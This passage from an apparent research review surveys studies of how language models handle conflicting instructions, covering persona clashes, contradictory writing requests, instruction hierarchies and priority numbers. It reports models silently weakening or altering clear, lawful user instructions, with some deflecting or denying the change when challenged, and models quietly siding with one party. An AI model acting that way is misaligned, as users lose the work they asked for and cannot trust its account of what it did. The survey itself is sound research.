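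The study used eight such pairs, including a buyer and a seller, a conservative and a progressive, and a helpful assistant and a cautious one. For each pair, five models answered 20 ordinary requests, such as whether to bet a day's income at the horse races. Ten requests leaned towards one persona and ten towards the other. The researchers also asked each model directly whether the two personas were compatible, and another language model classified the replies.

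| What the reply says about the conflict | Asked directly | During an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| The two personas' demands are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| There is some tension between them | 63% | 43% |
| Nothing | 4% | 50% |

All five models mentioned the conflict less often during tasks than when asked about it, but the size of the gap varied. Llama 3.1 8B acknowledged the conflict nearly every time when asked and hardly ever while answering a request. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention it unprompted. All five are small or medium-sized models, so the figures may not apply to the largest ones. A question about compatibility also prompts a model to look for a conflict. Raising one 96% of the time when asked shows that the models can recognise the problem, but they may not have noticed it while giving advice about the horses.

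In 45% of the task replies, the model followed one persona and dropped the other. It compromised in 30%, gave a separate answer for each persona in 23% and refused in 2%. Many of the compromises favoured one persona. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the compromises leaned towards the buyer.

Models also gave separate answers more often when the prompt described the personas one after the other, and took one side more often when it merged their traits into a single description. A prompt writer can therefore influence the outcome without knowing it.

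### What the user loses

Suppose a woman selling a used van asks an assistant with the buyer and seller personas to suggest a price, and it suggests a low one. If the assistant had mentioned that it couldn't serve both sides, she could have settled the conflict by replying that she was selling. Because it didn't, she had no reason to tell it.

The silence also makes her later feedback unreliable. She may accept the price because she doesn't know the assistant took the buyer's side. A learner that treats her acceptance as approval will conclude that she wanted a low price. The evaluator who saw only a log of the CUDA installation had the same problem.

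Stronger models also fail to point out much plainer contradictions. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues took 100 detailed writing requests and added demands that contradicted them. One request asks for an email of exactly five sentences and later requires at least ten. The researchers first asked models whether each request contained a contradiction. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of contradictions a model finds with the share of the contradictions it reports that are real. GPT-4o averaged 84.9% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3%.

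But when the same models were only asked to carry out requests with one or two contradictions, GPT-4o wrote the text without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet told the user about the problem in 45% of cases, in 36% asking for clarification and in 9% choosing a solution itself and saying so. The Claude models and GPT-4o mentioned the problem more often when a request contained more contradictions, so they were least likely to mention a single contradiction, which is probably the easiest for a user to overlook.

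### Ways to settle a conflict

*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a longer conversation. A user asks for a summary of the morning's emails that leaves out senders' names for privacy. After reading it, he asks who sent the email about the project deadline. An assistant could resolve this conflict in several ways.

| Rule | What the assistant does | When the rule doesn't help |
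|---|---|---|
| Rank by source | Nothing follows, because both instructions come from the same user | Sources have equal rank |
| Prefer the later instruction | Names the sender | The user forgot the earlier one and still wants it |
| Prefer the more specific instruction | Names this sender and leaves out names elsewhere | Both are equally specific |
| Infer the purpose | Names the sender if the privacy rule was for a summary that others might read | Several purposes fit |
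| Ask | Checks whether the earlier rule still applies | Nobody is there to answer, or the answer isn't worth the delay |
| Stop | Gives no name | The user needed the task done |

The assistant can address the intended goal directly only by inferring the purpose or asking. Following the later instruction is a shortcut that works because people who change their minds usually say so afterwards. Following the more specific one works because people tend to state exceptions narrowly. In the email example, both shortcuts agree with the most plausible purpose, so the assistant can safely answer.

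The shortcuts do worse on the request for an email of five sentences and also at least ten. The later instruction is the one for at least ten, but it may be left over from another draft. The two demands are equally specific, and it's hard to think of a purpose that explains both. A system could combine them using Bayes' rule, as with any other signals, but the result would mostly reflect its prior beliefs about how long emails should be.

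Ranking instructions by source determines whose goal counts, which is a separate problem from inferring what each goal is. Suppose a company tells its chatbot not to promise refunds, and a customer asks it to promise one. Both goals are clear, so understanding either party better wouldn't remove the conflict. Someone has to decide who has authority over refunds.

### Which instruction wins in practice

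An operator's policy normally comes first in the conversation, has the technical role "system", and carries a label such as "operator policy". Developers usually assume that a model follows a ranking because training taught it to give more weight to certain sources, but any of these three features could also affect which instruction it follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of each instruction the same and varied its position, role and label separately.

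In one of their scenarios, a model has to name the fields in a piece of data. The operator asks for camelCase, a configuration file specifies PascalCase, the user asks for kebab-case, a tool's output specifies capitals with underscores, and a saved note specifies lowercase with underscores. No reply can satisfy two of these instructions, and a program can check which one the model followed. Qwen3-8B followed the tool's output. The researchers wrote 1,080 scenarios with the help of AI agents and scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 models. They ran most models both with and without step-by-step thinking, which gave 26 configurations.

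When a user's line and a saved note were in the same message, the model followed whichever came first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the configuration. When they were in separate messages, that fell to between 23% and 63%. This suggests that a user who corrects herself at the end of a long message may get what she originally asked for, and that the correction would be more likely to work if she sent it in a new message.

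Putting an operator's instruction in the system role did not reliably give it priority. In all 24 configurations of the Qwen models, when an operator's instruction at the start of the conversation conflicted with a later instruction, the models followed the later one in most cases. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to prioritize system messages over developer messages, and both over user messages. When these models acted at all, they mostly followed the operator.

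The researchers also moved the same labelled policy from the system or developer message to a user message at the start of the conversation. In tasks about choosing tools and writing files, models then followed the policy over conflicting instructions more often in every configuration, with increases of 6 to 49 percentage points. The text and its place in the order hadn't changed, so the system or developer role itself must have weakened the policy.

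The Luce model assumes that each source of instructions has a fixed strength. If that were true, the results for pairs of conflicting instructions would predict what happens when three or five conflict. Giving each source its own strength improved these predictions for both gpt-oss models and for ten of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only three of the ten Qwen 3 configurations. Accounting for where the task appeared improved predictions in every configuration. Qwen 3's choices therefore depended heavily on the layout of the conversation, and a list of sources ranked by authority would describe them poorly.

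When two instructions conflicted, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one of them flagged or hedged the conflict. This figure excludes replies that asked a question without following either instruction, and the researchers identified the flags by keywords, which can miss some. Even so, a reader of one of these replies would rarely learn that the model had ignored another instruction.

### Rankings with many levels

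Written specifications are meant to make the ranking explicit. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that so few levels aren't enough for agents that take instructions from many sources. In a group chat, for example, administrators, moderators and ordinary members may all count as "users", so the ranking can't settle a disagreement between them.

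One proposal is to attach a priority number to each instruction. Under a rule at the start of the prompt, the lower number wins, and the later instruction wins if the numbers are equal. For example, a priority 2 instruction to indent code with tabs would override a priority 5 instruction to use four spaces, wherever the two appear. The developer or the surrounding software assigns the numbers so that users can't raise the priority of their own requests.

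Zhang and colleagues tested this on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels, using models from early 2026 or earlier. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%. To pass a task, a model had to satisfy every winning instruction, and coding tasks had an average of six. A model that has an independent 87% chance of satisfying each instruction will satisfy all six only 43% of the time. The models may therefore apply the ranking correctly in most individual conflicts despite their low scores.

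The number of levels independently affected accuracy. In three sets of coding tasks with the same number of winning instructions, accuracy fell by between 7 and 24 percentage points from the easiest set, which had no conflicts, to the hardest, which had 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4, which solved 15.5% of the main coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% with a high level of reasoning.

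The results also depended on how the priorities were written in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a notation in which higher numbers take priority, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 8.0. When they changed the numbers slightly but kept their order, GPT-5.4's result switched between pass and fail on 16.4% of tasks, though its overall accuracy rose a little. Even with just two priority levels, none of the models Laddha and colleagues tested reached 95% reliability in following the ranking.

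Better training may fix these errors, since the right answer follows mechanically from the priority numbers. It won't help anyone choose the numbers, which the benchmark assigns at random. Zhang and colleagues treat that as a separate task and suggest that software could base a number on the sender's role, a file's location or a publisher's reputation. A priority number also leaves out the purpose of an instruction. If a high-priority rule says "no names" and someone asks in a low-priority request who sent an email, a model that follows the numbers can't answer, even if the rule's author was thinking only of summaries.

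### Priorities that change with context

Tang and colleagues describe a model's priorities as a graph. Each node is an instruction or a value, such as creativity or factual accuracy. An arrow from one node to another means the model prioritizes the first over the second in a given context. A conventional ranking is a single chain of arrows, as in Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety before obedience and obedience before the robot's survival.

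The arrows can run in a circle, like the majority preferences for accuracy, clarity and brevity, and then no instruction ranks first. Their direction can also depend on the user. A novelist may want creativity to come before factual accuracy, while a researcher wants the reverse, so a specification with one fixed order will serve one of them badly. It could list the exceptions, but whoever writes it would have to foresee them, which is the difficulty the designer had with the lava.

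If priorities depend on context, a model also has to identify the context correctly. Tang and colleagues suggest that it check important claims about the situation against outside sources before acting on them. For example, it could confirm with an authorised user that an instruction in an email is genuine. That would help when the conflict comes from a false claim, but each check takes time.

The graph is useful for describing these problems, but Tang and colleagues don't test it or settle on a way to measure the arrows. It also shows what a model does, which may have little to do with what the user wants. Laddha and colleagues showed that swapping the order of two lines can change which one the model follows, which reverses an arrow on the graph. An arrow also reverses between the novelist and the researcher, but only that change reflects somebody's goal.

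Some conflicts between values have no agreed answer in any context. One of Tang and colleagues' examples is a city council that can afford either to modernise a hospital or to clean up a river. They say a model asked to choose could decline, set out the arguments from several points of view, or let the user decide beforehand which values come first. A user can reasonably set such priorities for her own affairs, but the council's choice affects many other people, so her priorities alone wouldn't settle it.

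### Instructions that contradict the examples

An instruction can also conflict with earlier turns in the conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) had a user ask for the answer "USA" to every question. They then inserted between one and 50 earlier questions that the assistant appeared to have answered with "EU", and asked a new one. Other versions paired an instruction to translate into Russian with earlier translations into French, or a casual style with a formal one.

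The 13 models varied widely in how often they followed the instruction. When it called for a fixed word or sentence, Llama 3.3 70B followed it 99% of the time on average, Claude Opus 4.6 49% and Qwen3 235B 1%. More than half of the models had mostly switched to the pattern by the third inserted answer. Averaged across models, instructions to perform tasks such as translation were followed 43% of the time, compared with 27% for fixed answers.

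Camassa and Shiller used three models to investigate why patterns are so strong. In one extra test, the models had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities". In another, they wrote varied sentences on a set topic and could ignore the question. The pattern overrode the labels about as easily as it overrode fixed answers, while the varied sentences held up at least as well as the translation and style tasks. A pattern therefore seems to get its strength from repeating the same short output.

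Following the pattern can be reasonable. In these conversations, the user sees wrong answers and keeps asking questions without complaint, which is some evidence that he no longer minds. Suppose the odds start at 100 to 1 that his instruction still stands, and a user who has stopped caring is three times as likely to let a wrong answer pass as one who still cares. After four uncorrected answers, the odds are still 100 to 81 that the instruction stands, but after five they are 243 to 100 against it.

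Such an inference could eventually justify switching, but hardly after one or two answers, which is when several models switched. The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when told to say that it loved being helpful or that the earth is round, but only 6% of the time when told to say the opposite. The user had asked for these statements. An assistant might reasonably doubt that anyone wants to read "The earth is flat" after every question, but it could have mentioned that doubt.

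Reasoning before answering helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it. Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68% on fixed answers, and GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on the other tasks. Hermes sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning but then gave the wrong one. Asking a model beforehand what it will do isn't a reliable safeguard either, because Llama 3.3 70B usually predicted that it would follow the pattern and then followed the instruction.

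### Clear instructions that a model changes

Models sometimes depart from an instruction even when nothing in the conversation contradicts it. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Models were expected either to write what the user asked for or to keep any suggested changes clearly separate. AlShikh counted a reply as a silent override if the model weakened or altered the instruction without saying so.

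Claude Opus 5.5 did this in 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The next highest rates were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The Claude figures count unfinished runs as having no override. Without those runs, the rates rise to 46.3% and 35.8%.

The gap between the Claude models and the rest is far too large to be chance, but some details are less certain. In legal tasks, for example, the two Claude models together had a rate of 70.8%, compared with 19.9% for the others. There were only about 12 tasks per business area, so the Claude figure is based on roughly two dozen replies. The overall rates also depend on how one distinguishes completing a vague instruction from changing a clear one.

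Even if the models were inferring what the user would want on reflection, they may have lacked information the user had. Suppose a manager asks for a contract with payment due in 15 days and no grace period, and the model adds a grace period to reduce disputes. That may work, but the manager may have given up something else in the negotiation to get those terms, and the model has no access to that information. If the model writes the contract as instructed and suggests the grace period in a separate note, she gets the same advice and can still refuse it.

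AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of their overrides, each in a four-turn conversation. In 75.4% of these conversations, the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. In 20.0%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence about why the changes happened, since a model under pressure may simply agree with an accusation. But they do show that a user who notices a change can often get the model to acknowledge it.

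### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asked about every possible conflict would be tiresome. Whether a question is worth its cost depends on how likely the assistant is to guess right and on how bad a wrong guess would be. Let p be the probability that the likelier reading is the intended one, and let L be the loss if the assistant silently acts on the wrong one. If it acts and adds a note about its choice, the note costs n to read, and the user can correct a mistake at a cost of F. A question costs q, including the delay. The expected costs are

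choose silently: (1 − p) · L

choose and say so: n + (1 − p) · F

ask first: q

Suppose the user loses 20 minutes to a mistake made without a note, 4 minutes to a mistake made with one, 0.2 minutes to reading the note, and 3 minutes to a question. If the assistant has already done something irreversible, such as sending an email, the note comes too late and the user loses 20 minutes to the mistake either way.

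| Expected cost in minutes | 80% sure, reversible | 80% sure, irreversible | 95% sure, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose silently | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Choose and say so | 1.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Ask first | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When the user can easily change a draft, it's best for the assistant to write it and note which choice it made. Asking first is better when the step is irreversible and the assistant is fairly unsure. If the assistant is nearly certain, it should act without asking, unless a mistake would be much worse than losing 20 minutes. These figures assume that the assistant knows how sure it is, the user reads the note, and she answers the question clearly.

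Many models rarely ask for clarification, even when they should. In *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, Gupta tested four models on 400 prompts that were ambiguous, contradictory, nonsensical or lacking in detail. Depending on the model, 58.0% to 98.8% of replies gave a substantive answer when the model should have asked for clarification, refused or deferred. Telling the models to ask for clarification reduced this rate only for GPT-4.1-mini.

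These rates may exaggerate the harm, because a substantive answer isn't always a mistake, as the reversible case above shows. Such tests can also easily mislead. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to refuse long runs of ambiguous prompts only because the prompts were put one after another in the same conversation.

Agents that carry out longer tasks have the same difficulty. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, found that instructions about when to ask and when to go ahead were among the three kinds that models broke most often. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of these instructions, far fewer than most models, so at least one recent model can follow such a rule when it has one. In one set of tasks, 29.5% of attempts ended after a single turn by the agent, with no reply from the user. Some of these attempts succeeded anyway, and asking a question would only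 have delayed them.

The way a model asks about a contradiction affects what the user has to do. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked for an email that was both five sentences long and at least ten, it pointed out the contradiction and offered to write a specific version, giving its length and opening line. The user then only has to choose between complete options, which is easier than explaining what she wants from the email. This also works if she hadn't decided on a length before she saw the options.
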